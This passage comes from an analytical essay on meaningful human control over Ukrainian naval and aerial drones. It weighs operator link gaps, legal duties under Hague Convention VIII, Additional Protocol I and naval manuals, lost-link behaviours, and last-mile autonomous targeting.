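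A critic could accept that consequence. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, so long use of a weapon doesn't show that people control it properly. Hardly any weapon has ever met the standard, which is a good reason not to write it into a treaty on autonomous weapons but doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer what they see as a better reason to reject it: a person can control an outcome without being close to it in time or space. They describe a disagreement about how far this goes. Roorda, whom they cite, thinks that following NATO's targeting procedures before launch can be enough. Asaro and others insist on a "near-time decision", in which a person starts each individual attack shortly before it happens.

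The near-time rule is a more plausible premise than control until impact. It allows a torpedo, because the crew picks the ship and fires within minutes of the hit. It rules out a boat that left ten hours ago with a fixed target and has had no contact since. But the rule needs to specify how close to the hit the human input must come.

### Minutes and hours

A defender of the original argument can reply that torpedoes and missiles are poor comparisons. Many missiles fly for minutes, while a drone boat may travel for hours among civilian traffic. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea of meaningful human control to a worry about weapons that operate unsupervised over a wide area for a long time. Scharre and Sayler likewise write, in a 2016 policy brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the freedom to select targets "over a wide area" would distinguish fully autonomous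 weapons from today's.

Israel's Harpy NG can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, treat this weapon as a problem because a mobile radar may move next to a school or hospital during those hours.

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and its effects and on what might go wrong in between. An expert archer, for example, feels the wind changing and shoots during a lull. The arrow is in flight only for a moment, so what the archer knew about the wind is still true when the arrow lands.

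A simple calculation shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose that changes which would make an attack wrong happen at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour. A hospital ship might tie up beside the target, or the target might leave and a civilian ship take its berth. The chance that at least one such change happens during a gap of *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

If *r* is 0.1, there is one such change every ten hours on average. The chance of no change in a given minute is then about 0.9983, and the chance of none in 30 minutes is 0.9983 to the 30th power, or about 0.95. The chance of missing a change is therefore about 5% in a 30-minute gap and 63% in a ten-hour gap.

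The rates in the table are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured how often such changes happen around naval targets.

| Gap before impact | 0.005 changes an hour | 0.1 changes an hour | 2 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.04% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 0.25% | 5% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 5% | 63% | almost 100% |

In the middle column, the risk is less than 1% for a missile that flies for five minutes and 63% for a boat sent off for ten hours with no further contact. So the reply about hours is a serious argument in the case of that kind of boat.

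This argument is much weaker against a boat that stays in touch, because the risk depends on the time since the operator's last informed decision rather than the length of the trip. At 0.1 changes an hour, there is an 86% chance of at least one change during a 20-hour journey. But an operator who gets a clear picture every half-hour and can still turn the boat away can catch any change that happened before the latest update. The remaining risk is that something changes between that update and impact, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If the link fails only for the last five minutes, the risk is 0.8%, the same as for the missile, however long the boat has been at sea.

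The rate also varies by location, and is probably close to zero in the middle of the Black Sea and much higher near a busy port. At two changes an hour, a half-hour gap is as risky as a ten-hour gap at 0.1 changes an hour. Jamming near the target therefore causes gaps where they are riskiest.

The formula doesn't determine what risk is acceptable. A 5% chance of hitting a ferry full of passengers is far worse than a 5% chance of hitting an empty barge, but the formula counts each as one change. It also relies on the operator recognising what has changed when the picture comes back, which is optimistic at night and under fire.

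### What planning can do instead

People can lower the risk without shortening the gap between inputs by choosing a target, place and time where little is likely to change. In the table, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.005 makes ten hours without human input no riskier than half an hour at the higher rate. This is the best answer to the point about boats that travel for hours.

SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined such limits in a report it wrote with the ICRC. By its reasoning, as in the ICRC's later working paper, old information about a naval vessel is fairly safe to rely on, while a bridge needs real-time checks. (Ukraine attacked both.)

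Devitt goes further in a 2023 chapter, also called *Meaningful human command*, which proposes "advance control directives". These are modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Before a mission, commanders would simulate possible situations, with fast events slowed down and slow ones speeded up, and authorise what the machine may do in each. Devitt thinks this could suit long, slow operations in which nobody could concentrate the whole time.

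The chapter also describes a more modest arrangement for the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat. The boat crosses the ocean by itself. People operate it remotely when it has to avoid a collision or when something else needs human attention, so their input is intermittent.

Control directives differ from medical advance directives in two ways that weaken the comparison. Commanders decide what may happen to strangers rather than to themselves, and only a machine is present to apply their instructions, whereas a doctor at the bedside can interpret a patient's.

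Planning such an attack is also demanding. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon lists what a general would have to consider before sending an autonomous weapon, including whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether the staff could switch it off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite his list, doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it. SIPRI concludes that people would have to supervise the weapon during the attack in all but the most static and predictable settings.

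So planning can partly replace live contact, more so in strikes on a warship at sea than on a bridge or a ship in a commercial port. Requiring control until impact is too strict, but a weaker standard is defensible. A strike is under meaningful control if a person made an informed choice of target recently enough, given what could change afterwards and what the weapon might do on its own. Intermittent input can meet that standard or fall far short of it.

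### Five boats

Nearly everyone would accept that a naval drone is under meaningful human control if a person watches live video throughout, picks out a moored warship and can call off the attack until the last second. Each case below changes one feature of this example.

- Silent crossing: the boat has no contact for ten hours at sea. The link returns well before the harbour, and a person picks the warship on live video.
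- Target fixed at launch: a person chooses a particular moored warship before the boat leaves. There is no contact during the ten hours that follow.
- Five-second veto: the link is perfect, but software picks the ship. The attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it within five seconds.
- Commands without pictures: a person chooses the warship from a recent photograph and can abort at any time, but receives nothing from the boat.
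- Ferry between updates: a person picks the warship on live video, and the link then drops for ten minutes. A ferry enters the harbour and passes close to the warship, and the boat strikes before the next update.

The table shows what each definition implies about whether the strike is under adequate human control. These are inferences, since nobody wrote the definitions with such boats in mind.

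| Definition | Silent crossing | Target fixed at launch | Five-second veto | Commands without pictures | Ferry between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, with Roff and Moyes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | If the old information holds | Probably not | If the old information holds | Yes, if nobody could have foreseen the ferry |
| Sharkey and ICRAC | Yes | No | No | No | No |
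| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes | Doubtful after ten hours | No | Doubtful without a late check | Probably |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes | Only if the boat can respond to changes | Probably not | Only if warnings reach the operator | No |
| Ekelhof | Yes | If the planning still holds | Unclear | If the planning still holds | If the planning covered ferries |
| ICRC, and the CCW draft of December 2025 | Yes | Not covered | Probably not | Not covered | Not covered |
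| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Yes | Autonomous, so needs senior approval | Yes | Yes |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes | If the boat can follow its constraints | Unclear | If the boat can follow its constraints | If the boat can follow its constraints |
| Nayak and colleagues, separate check on aborting | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The boat that makes the silent crossing passes almost every test, although it best fits the phrase "occasional updates". The exception is the score by Nayak and colleagues, because it penalises losing the abort channel in mid-sea as heavily as losing it just before impact.

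The definitions disagree more when a person fixes the boat's target at launch. The American directive would allow this, but nobody could carry out the late check that Amoroso and Tamburrini want for targets chosen during planning. The Red Cross limits and the CCW draft mainly concern weapons that choose their own targets, so they barely apply to this boat, but that does not show that anyone controls it.

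The five-second veto gives some of the worst control, even though it has the best connection. At top speed, a Magura covers about 110 metres in that time. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, argues that people under such pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. Someone who expects an attack may see men loading rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. Sharkey blames this sort of rushed veto for the American Patriot system shooting down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, which killed three people.

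An operator who can send commands but receives no pictures from the boat has to learn of any reason to abort from another source, such as a satellite image, an agent on shore or a radio message from the harbour. If one of those would reliably warn the operator in time, this boat may be under better control than its lack of a camera suggests. Without such a source, the boat differs from one with a fixed target mainly in having an abort button, which the operator would have no reason to press. The boat still gets full marks for the button on the score by Nayak and colleagues.

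The boat that meets the ferry is the hardest case. Suppose the same operator sends the same boat on another night and loses contact for the same ten minutes, but no ferry comes. The operator knew and could do just as much on both nights. If the operator lacked control on the night the ferry came, they also lacked it on the other night, and it was only luck that no ferry came.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are committed to this conclusion because their tracking condition depends on what the system would have done if the facts had been different. A boat that would have struck with a ferry present fails the condition even when there is no ferry. Horowitz and Scharre's definition is less strict because it depends on whether the operator knew enough when making the decision. Devitt observes that people have judged long-range weapons this way for most of the weapons' history, seeing unforeseen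 harm to bystanders as terrible but not immoral.

The ferry's timetable might settle some of the disagreement. If the ferry crosses at 6:00 every morning, an operator who attacks at 5:55 without checking did not know enough, even by the more lenient standard. If the crossing was an unscheduled evacuation, the two views still conflict.

### The verdict on the strikes of 2022 and 2023

The argument mostly fails for the attacks with detailed accounts. In the strike on the *Ivan Golubets*, the operators saw the ship on a screen, received an order at once and hit it. Almost nothing could have changed between their decision and the impact. On that evidence, they had meaningful control by nearly every definition. The possible exception is ICRAC's, which also requires enough time to deliberate. The operators had little to deliberate about, because the target was a minesweeper at its own naval base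 during a battle, but the same haste would have been alarming with an unidentified ship.

At Novorossiysk, too, the operators recognised the warship before they struck. Ukrainska Pravda reports an earlier order to leave a tanker alone, which is especially good evidence of control.

Some early accounts also described the boats as remotely controlled. The Russian-installed governor of Sevastopol, Mikhail Razvozhaev, called them "remote-controlled surface vehicles" on the day of the October raid, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Launches Unprecedented Drone Attack on Russian Black Sea Fleet’s Sevastopol Headquarters*. In Euromaidan Press' *Better than Moskva*, Zablotskyi calls the raid a remote attack by operators hundreds of kilometres away. Both descriptions give little detail about how the boats worked, but they show that "autonomous" was never the agreed term, even on the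 Russian side.

In the failed mission of September 2022, operators lost control of the boats, but no force was used without control because no boat attacked after the link went down. An explosive boat adrift is still a danger to whoever finds it. If the boats had gone on to Sevastopol alone, they would have resembled the boat with a fixed target, out of contact for an hour or more before impact.

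The attack on the Kerch Bridge is more troubling because two civilians died even though people chose the bridge and redirected at least one of the boats near the end. No published account suggests that the operators wanted to spare the people on the road but couldn't get a command through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a system can be under meaningful human control while people use it for bad ends. Even with a perfect link, there would still be questions about the operators' judgement, including whether they knew enough about the traffic and gave it enough weight.

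The argument comes closest to succeeding in the inner bay at Sevastopol, where jamming left little contact with the boats. If pictures and commands got through only in fragments, nobody could be sure of noticing a civilian vessel or stopping a boat in time, much as with the ferry. Vice Admiral Neizhpapa's knowledge of the bay would have helped with steering, but he could not have known from it which vessels were there that night. Most of what the boats could hit in a naval base under attack was probably military, though this is less certain of the oil harbour, where one of the boats went. This part of the raid may have lacked meaningful control under the stricter definitions, but under the more permissive ones, the choice of a naval base as the target area does much to make up for the poor link.

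There is too little evidence to judge the strikes on the *Ivan Khurs* and the tanker *SIG*. It is unclear whether commands reached the drone boat in the first strike, and nobody has said who identified the tanker in the second.

If boats did lay the mines that damaged four Russian ships in the autumn of 2023, those attacks most clearly fail the standard of the original argument, since nobody could have called off the explosions. They would probably also fail Amoroso and Tamburrini's test of tight limits on space and time. Laying mines only in waters off a naval base limits the space, but a mine may lie there for weeks. One of the four ships was a rescue tug, which a person watching a screen might or might not have decided to hit.

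### What would make a strike a failure of control

Intermittent input would mean a strike lacked meaningful human control only if two conditions were met. First, in the last stretch before impact, the operators could not see what was happening or could not stop the boat. Second, the last human decision was inadequate for what followed, either because it named no particular target and left the choice to software, or because the facts behind it could easily have changed. A strike with a perfect link could also lack meaningful human control if software chose the ship and the operator merely let the attack go ahead.

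The records that could show this are the time of the last picture the operators received, the time of the last command the boat accepted, and the boat's instructions for losing contact. The strike on the *Ivan Golubets* would be a failure of human control only if the account from the bunker were false. The strike on the SIG would be one if the operators had sent the boat to a stretch of sea and its software had picked out a tanker of roughly the right shape.

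Most of the other attacks have no such account, so the claim could be wrong about the famous strikes but right about some obscure ones. It could be right about only a limited number, because a boat that loses contact and sinks has not used force on anyone. Only boats that lost contact and still hit something are relevant, and few attacks succeeded in the first year. A boat that hit the wrong vessel might not be counted as a success, but Russia would have had good reason to publicise it. None of the detailed accounts describes such a strike.

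## The law on weapons that lose contact with their operators

States are still arguing over a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but older law already applies to a boat that loses contact with its operators. Some of that law predates computers. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid large numbers of contact mines, which explode when any ship touches them. The mines stayed dangerous long after the sailors who laid them had left.

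### The one-hour rule of 1907

Two years after that war, a peace conference at The Hague adopted Convention VIII on naval mines. Its first article, in the text that the US State Department's Office of the Historian reproduces, bans three things:

- drifting contact mines, unless they turn harmless within an hour of the moment when "the person who laid them ceases to control them"
- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose
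- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The convention does not require people to control a weapon until it explodes, but it limits the danger that remains after they lose control. It allows an anchored mine to lie unattended for weeks and sink a ship that nobody selected, provided the mine stays where it was laid. Those who lay mines must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow.

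The 1907 Hague Convention VIII does not bind either side in Ukraine as a treaty. It applies only if every state at war is a party, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* lists neither Russia nor Ukraine. The preamble names the Russian emperor among the rulers at the conference, but the list shows no Russian signature. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a legal history of the treaty, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only contact mines, not modern mines that sense a passing ship. The mines that Ukrainian boats reportedly laid off Sevastopol in 2023 were probably the modern kind.

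The convention matters today mainly through customary law, the rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as law. *From technology to law*, an article on sea drones in the International Review of the Red Cross, concludes that the convention's core principles have become custom. The case for customary status is probably stronger for the general principle that a weapon should not stay dangerous once its users have lost control of it than for the exact one-hour limit.

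The article proposes a new law that would extend the rule to sea drones. An uncrewed boat would have to neutralise itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight, and a boat on a one-way attack would have to do so after missing its target. The boat that turned up near Sevastopol in September 2022, four days after its link failed, would have broken such a rule if its charge was still live.

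In an hour, a mine drifting on a one-knot current moves less than two kilometres, while a Magura covers about 40 kilometres at cruising speed and nearly 80 at top speed. On the failed mission of September 2022, the boats were still an hour or an hour and a half from the harbour when the link broke. If they had sailed on alone under a one-hour rule, they would have become harmless before they arrived or just as they did. In the jammed inner bay that October, the boats were probably minutes from their targets, so the same rule would have made no difference. A one-hour rule protects ships that meet a stray weapon later, but does little for a ferry beside the target.

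The torpedo rule suits the boats even less well. At the Kerch Bridge, the first boat missed its pillar and the team turned it around for another try. The proposed rule would have required the boat to disarm after the miss, although people were still steering it. That requirement made sense for a torpedo in 1907 because nobody could steer it after it missed. A boat with a working link should instead have to disarm when its operators lose control of it.

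### The duty to call off an attack

Civilians near a target get more protection from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Russia and Ukraine are both parties. Article 57 imposes duties before and during an attack (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Once an attack is under way, it "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.

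These duties apply in full to attacks from the sea on objectives on land, presumably including the Kerch Bridge and the oil facility at Sevastopol. They also apply to naval attacks that may harm civilians on land, as a strike in a port might. For other fighting at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which may be slightly less demanding, and naval law governs the rest.

The usual guide to the law of naval warfare is the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement by experts that does not bind states. Its precautions apply to everyone who must "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack, including both the commander and a pilot at the controls. They must take all feasible measures to find out whether anything non-military is in the area, and must call off the attack as soon as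 it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive.

If an operator can still send commands but no longer receives video or any other information, nothing new can "become apparent", and the duty to cancel never takes effect. Taken alone, this would let an army escape the duty by leaving out the camera. The duties to verify the target and gather information largely prevent this, because they oblige people to look if they feasibly can. Information from another source can also trigger the duty to cancel. For example, if an observer on shore reports that a ferry has tied up beside the warship, the operator must use the working command channel to stop the boat.

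Even a warship can become protected from attack while a naval drone is out of contact with its operator. The San Remo Manual exempts vessels that have surrendered, but a crew can hardly surrender to a drone that nobody is monitoring.

In the opposite case, the operator can see the ferry but cannot send a command. Article 57's sentence on cancelling an attack does not contain the word "feasible". Read literally, it would mean that a gunner broke the law whenever a civilian walked into view after the shell was fired. It makes more sense to read it as a duty to stop an attack while that is still possible. On that reading, the operator does not break the law by failing to stop an attack that cannot be stopped, but must still try any other channel. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so the operator's side should arguably warn the ferry by radio if it can.

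The harder legal questions then concern the people who chose the boat. If they expected the link to fail near the target, and had another weapon that could do the job without losing contact, they would need a good reason for not using it. What they should have expected depends on earlier experience. The loss of contact in September 2022 seems to have surprised the Ukrainian team, but after the jamming at Sevastopol that October, anyone planning another harbour raid should have foreseen the risk. The extra communication channels on later boats are a precaution of the kind Article 57 requires when feasible, though military need alone would explain them.

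Existing law therefore has no fixed rule that a link must stay open until impact, though Sharkey's conditions come close to demanding one. It does require people to keep the ability to stop an attack where that is feasible and would help to spare civilians. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A force with only one kind of boat may therefore be able to use it lawfully where a better-equipped force could not.

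An operator with a good link also has more legal responsibility. If someone redirected the second boat at Kerch because of the train, as Euromaidan Press reports, they could also have called off the attack, so the duty to cancel applied to them in full, and they had to consider whatever else they knew about the people on the bridge.

### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same protocol addresses part of the problem at an earlier stage. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

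A useful review of a boat that may lose contact with its operator has to cover what the boat does afterwards. The same boat could be acceptable if it turns back when the signal fails but not if it looks for another target. Reviewers could also approve it for attacks on warships in open water but not in a crowded commercial port.

Rapid development makes legal review difficult. Only about two months passed between Ukraine's first prototypes and its first attempt on Sevastopol. Later models had different communications and charges, and any such change could alter the result of a review. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or let an outsider check them, so a state can comply without revealing anything to the public about how a weapon behaves.

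### Warship or weapon?

Legal duties also depend on how the law classifies the boat. In 1856, European powers abolished privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels. Under the modern law of naval warfare, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking the enemy or enforcing a blockade. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears that state's marks, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

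American naval lawyers think a warship's officer and crew can be somewhere else. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) shares with the Navy and Coast Guard, allows warships to be "remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo, who teach at the US Naval War College, explain in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that before an uncrewed vessel can fight, it must either receive warship status or be launched by a warship.

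Applied strictly, this would cause trouble for Ukraine. Its boats set out from the shore, and *From technology to law* finds no public evidence that Ukraine has classified them as warships or even registered them as ships. Ukraine usually calls the Maguras naval drones or weapons. The missiles that sank the *Moskva* were also launched from the shore, and nobody expects a missile to be a warship. If the boats are weapons too, they don't have to be warships either.

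*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition* (2025) accepts that remotely commanded and even autonomous vessels can be warships, but it classes the "remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable" boats of both Russia and Ukraine as weapons. James Kraska, who co-wrote the manual, notes this in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). The US Naval War College publishes the manual, which aims to restate the law as it is. An international group of experts wrote the original edition.

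*From technology to law* reaches the same conclusion as the manual but criticises its reasoning. The treaty definition of a warship does not depend on whether the vessel is expendable or full of explosives. The article relies instead on the crew requirement, arguing that the treaty explicitly requires people on board. That overstates the text, which says "manned by a crew" without specifying where the crew must be. Still, requiring people on board is the more natural reading, because states drafted the phrase when every warship had people on it.

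The boats of 2022 and 2023 are weapons under either argument. The disagreement would matter for a large uncrewed vessel that fired missiles and returned, which could be a warship under the Newport Manual but would still be a weapon under the article's argument.

The article compares sea drones mainly with mines, since both have nobody on board and can drift into the path of the wrong ship. It rejects a comparison with missiles because missiles are single-use and follow a fixed path. That reason is weak, as the explosive boats were also single-use and many missiles can change course. An explosive boat is much like a guided missile while a pilot is watching and steering it. It becomes more like a mine when the link fails and it drifts with a live charge, so the mine comparison works best in the situation the one-hour rule was meant for.

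Mei Ching Liu doubts that either category fits all such craft. In *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), a commentary for the Singapore research institute RSIS, she notes that the parties to a sea battle must search for and care for shipwrecked people, but a small drone has no room for survivors. She proposes that states classify each type separately. She also suggests that the state of registration might be responsible if a drone is a ship, and the commanders if it is a weapon. This distinction probably matters less in wartime because, whatever the boat's status, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and a commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty.

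### Who must be in command

If the boat is a warship, a commissioned officer must command it and its crew must be under military discipline, so civilian contractors could not operate it alone. According to *From technology to law*, a computer could not command it either, because only a person can hold a commission.

This could have mattered for the boats that attacked Kerch and Novorossiysk, because the SBU is a security service, not part of the navy. Additional Protocol I defines armed forces broadly, as all organised forces and units under a command responsible to the state. A lawyer defending the boats' status as warships would still have to show that the SBU's operators fell within that definition and that a properly commissioned officer was in charge.

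If the boat is a weapon, it needs no commanding officer of its own, like a torpedo. The duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out the attack. The American handbook requires military commanders and personnel to direct and execute belligerent rights from any platform, "however classified", so in practice there is little scope for anyone else to take over.

Neither status requires anyone to stay in contact with the boat. Kraska reports that the new Newport Manual allows a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making" to be under the command of an officer ashore. *From technology to law* disagrees when no human has any part in the decisions. On the Newport view, command means authority and responsibility, so an officer can command a vessel they cannot currently reach. This is practical, because otherwise an enemy could take away a warship's legal status by jamming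 its signal. But it also means that a boat can legally have a commander when nobody has meaningful control over it.

Naval lawyers may get newer guidance on such questions. Experts began revising the San Remo Manual in September 2025, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*.

### What the boat should do when the link fails

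People decide on a boat's lost-link behaviour before it leaves, and each option has different legal consequences.

| Behaviour | Does the attack end? | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | A boat with a live charge is now much like a drifting mine. |
| Return | Yes | The boat crosses shipping routes again with nobody watching. |
| Continue | No | Nobody can cancel, so everything depends on earlier checks. |
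| Self-destruct | Yes | The explosion may hurt people nearby whom nobody can see. |

When a drone boat loses contact, stopping is safest if the boat also disarms itself. The 1907 wording requires weapons to become "harmless", which they can do without exploding. A stopped boat can still drift into a neutral country's waters, where the San Remo Manual forbids hostile actions. Whether it counts as a ship or a weapon would matter there, because ships generally have a right of innocent passage through another state's territorial sea, but weapons do not.

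Having a boat return best preserves the chance of human control, since its operators may regain contact on the way. Two boats did return in September 2022. But keeping enough fuel for the journey home roughly halves a boat's reach, and Article 57 is unlikely to require that reserve on every mission.

Whether a drone boat may lawfully continue its attack after losing contact depends mostly on what it is heading for. If a person has just picked out a warship and the link drops for the last few seconds, the boat's legal position is much the same as a torpedo's. If it is heading for a berth that someone chose hours ago, it may hit whatever is there now. Additional Protocol I bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. A boat bound for a berth is more likely to pass that test if the berth is in a closed naval base than if ferries also use it. Using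 a boat that can choose a new target for itself is harder still to justify, unless its users have good reason to expect it to find only lawful targets.

Self-destruction removes the danger to ships that come by later and keeps the boat out of enemy hands. The SBU destroyed three boats off Yalta to prevent their capture, but its operators gave the order. A boat that self-destructs automatically could explode beside a fishing boat. The protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so blowing up one's own boat to prevent its capture may not count as an attack, and the detailed precautions might not apply. The duty of constant care would still apply, because it covers military operations in general.

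No single response to lost contact suits a whole mission. Turning back makes sense if contact fails in the middle of the Black Sea, before the operators have confirmed a target. Continuing is easier to justify in the last seconds, after they have chosen a ship and when little can change. A defender with a jammer could easily stop a boat that aborted whenever it lost its signal. Attackers therefore have a strong military reason to let boats continue, and existing law permits it if the checks people made beforehand are good enough to remain valid until impact.

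## Later weapons that strike with less human contact

Small aerial drones in Ukraine already continue their attacks when jamming cuts off their pilots. Many are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the usual method, called last-mile targeting. While the video still works, the pilot selects a target on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier. The drone then flies at it, even if the signal fails.

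### Drones that finish an attack alone

With last-mile targeting, a person chooses a particular target from a live picture and may lose contact with the drone seconds later. The time between the choice and the strike depends on how far away the software can lock on. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says this distance has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in ideal conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, for example, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 and two in 72. A soldier could surrender in that time, though a bunker would hardly change.

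The military benefit seems to be large. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, because an attack no longer needs a steady signal or a highly skilled pilot. CSIS also reports that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. These figures roughly agree. If each drone has a 15% chance of success, it takes nearly seven on average to get one hit, and at 75% it takes 1.3. (CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is too modest for most of that range, since going from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold rise.)

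CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. It notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes targeting modules that cost about $70, gave the Kyiv Independent a similar figure, a rise from 20% to 80%. That figure was a preliminary result from one brigade using his product. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones. None of these figures measures how often a drone hit the wrong target, so they are better evidence of why armies want the software than of the harm it does.

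### How jamming moves decisions into the machine

A jammer near the target disrupts a drone's radio signal more as the drone approaches, so pilots tend to lose the video feed late in the attack.

If the picture fails 500 metres from a truck, software that can lock on from only 300 metres is useless, but software with a range of one kilometre lets the pilot mark the truck in time. If the defender then installs a stronger jammer that cuts the picture two kilometres out, the pilot can no longer mark anything. The attacker can give up, find another way to communicate, or load the drone with software that searches for trucks and recognises them. If the attacker uses that software, it chooses the target, although nobody intended to take that decision away from the pilot.

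Some Ukrainian products are already close to this point. CSIS describes ZIR, an add-on module that can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars, among other things, and can guide a drone by itself from up to three kilometres away. Users can upload a mission for the drone to find and attack targets in a set zone without communication, and its developer's stated goal is full autonomy. Using information up to the end of 2024, CSIS nevertheless concluded that people still made the decision to attack and could override the software.

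Better recognition also makes the pilot's choice of target less final. Simple software follows a patch of pixels and loses a vehicle that drives into shadow. Azhnyuk's newer software can recognise the vehicle as it passes through shadows or trees, but it could still switch to a similar car that comes out of the same trees. This usually won't matter much on a battlefield full of military vehicles, but it could matter on a road that civilians use.

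Engineers are also trying to extend how far a drone can fly by itself after a person chooses its target. In a test that the Kyiv Independent watched, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to an attack drone, which used its own camera to find the car. Light rain blurred the camera and sent the attack drone off course for some 20 minutes. Its operators did not intervene, and it eventually corrected its course. The method could let a drone attack a chosen target from 100 kilometres away or more, so the time between the human choice and the strike could grow from under a minute to an hour. According to the newspaper, Ukraine does not plan to let its long-range drones choose their own targets soon, because the drones spend too much time over cities.

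Drones can also resist jamming without becoming autonomous. Some FPV drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands, which radio jammers can't disrupt. Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike drones from everything* (2026) reports that sea drones carried FPVs of this kind to the ports of Tuapse and Novorossiysk the previous September. The cable limits the FPV's range, but the sea drone first brings it close to the target. This gives a person a live view closer to the harbour at the stage when jamming would otherwise threaten it, provided the sea drone itself can still communicate with its operators.

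### The submarine at Novorossiysk

Underwater drones are harder to keep in contact with, because satellite radio signals barely penetrate seawater. On 15 December 2025, the SBU announced that it and the Ukrainian navy had used one, the Sub Sea Baby, against a Russian submarine at its pier in Novorossiysk. The submarine belonged to the Varshavyanka class, which NATO calls Kilo, and carried cruise missiles. The SBU said the attack had put the submarine out of action.

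Outsiders could check only part of this. The War Zone's *Ukraine Claims World’s First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) reports that the SBU confirmed directly to the website that the weapon was an underwater drone, but the website could not verify this independently. The number of drones is also unclear. Plunkett and Barton's *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025) refers to one, while Marine Technology News' *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage* (2025) refers to several.

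Russia denied that the attack had damaged any vessel or injured any crew. Satellite images in The War Zone's *Aftermath Of Ukraine’s Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) show a damaged pier, and some observers placed the centre of the blast about 20 metres from the submarine's stern. An explosion that close could well have seriously damaged the submarine, but the images don't prove that it did.

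The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) later added, in *New details of unique special operation*, that it had first destroyed a Russian patrol aircraft at Yeysk, which it described as the only one of its type in the Black Sea that could have detected the drone. In that statement, the SBU explained how the drone avoided discovery but did not mention who or what steered it.

Commentators have filled the gap with opposite guesses, and it is hard to see how an outsider could know whether either is right. The military analyst Viktor Kevlyuk, in LB.ua's *Strike on submarine. Black Sea Fleet and Baba Parazka* (2025), writes without naming a source that the weapon never lost communications on the way, and he gives most of the credit to the planners and operators. According to Euromaidan Press, the drone followed programmed waypoints under autonomous guidance, on a journey of almost a week that ended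 with several hours in shallow water.

H I Sutton's analysis is more cautious. He concluded from the footage that the drone must have passed ships and barges at the harbour entrance and then turned sharply back towards the submarine, according to NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* (2025). He called this "extremely challenging navigation". A skilled operator with a picture could have done it, and perhaps a computer with an accurate map could have too, so the route doesn't show whether a person was steering. Kevlyuk also mentions Russian reports of a craft that travelled on the surface and only partly submerged near the target. Such a craft could have kept an antenna above the water for most or all of the journey.

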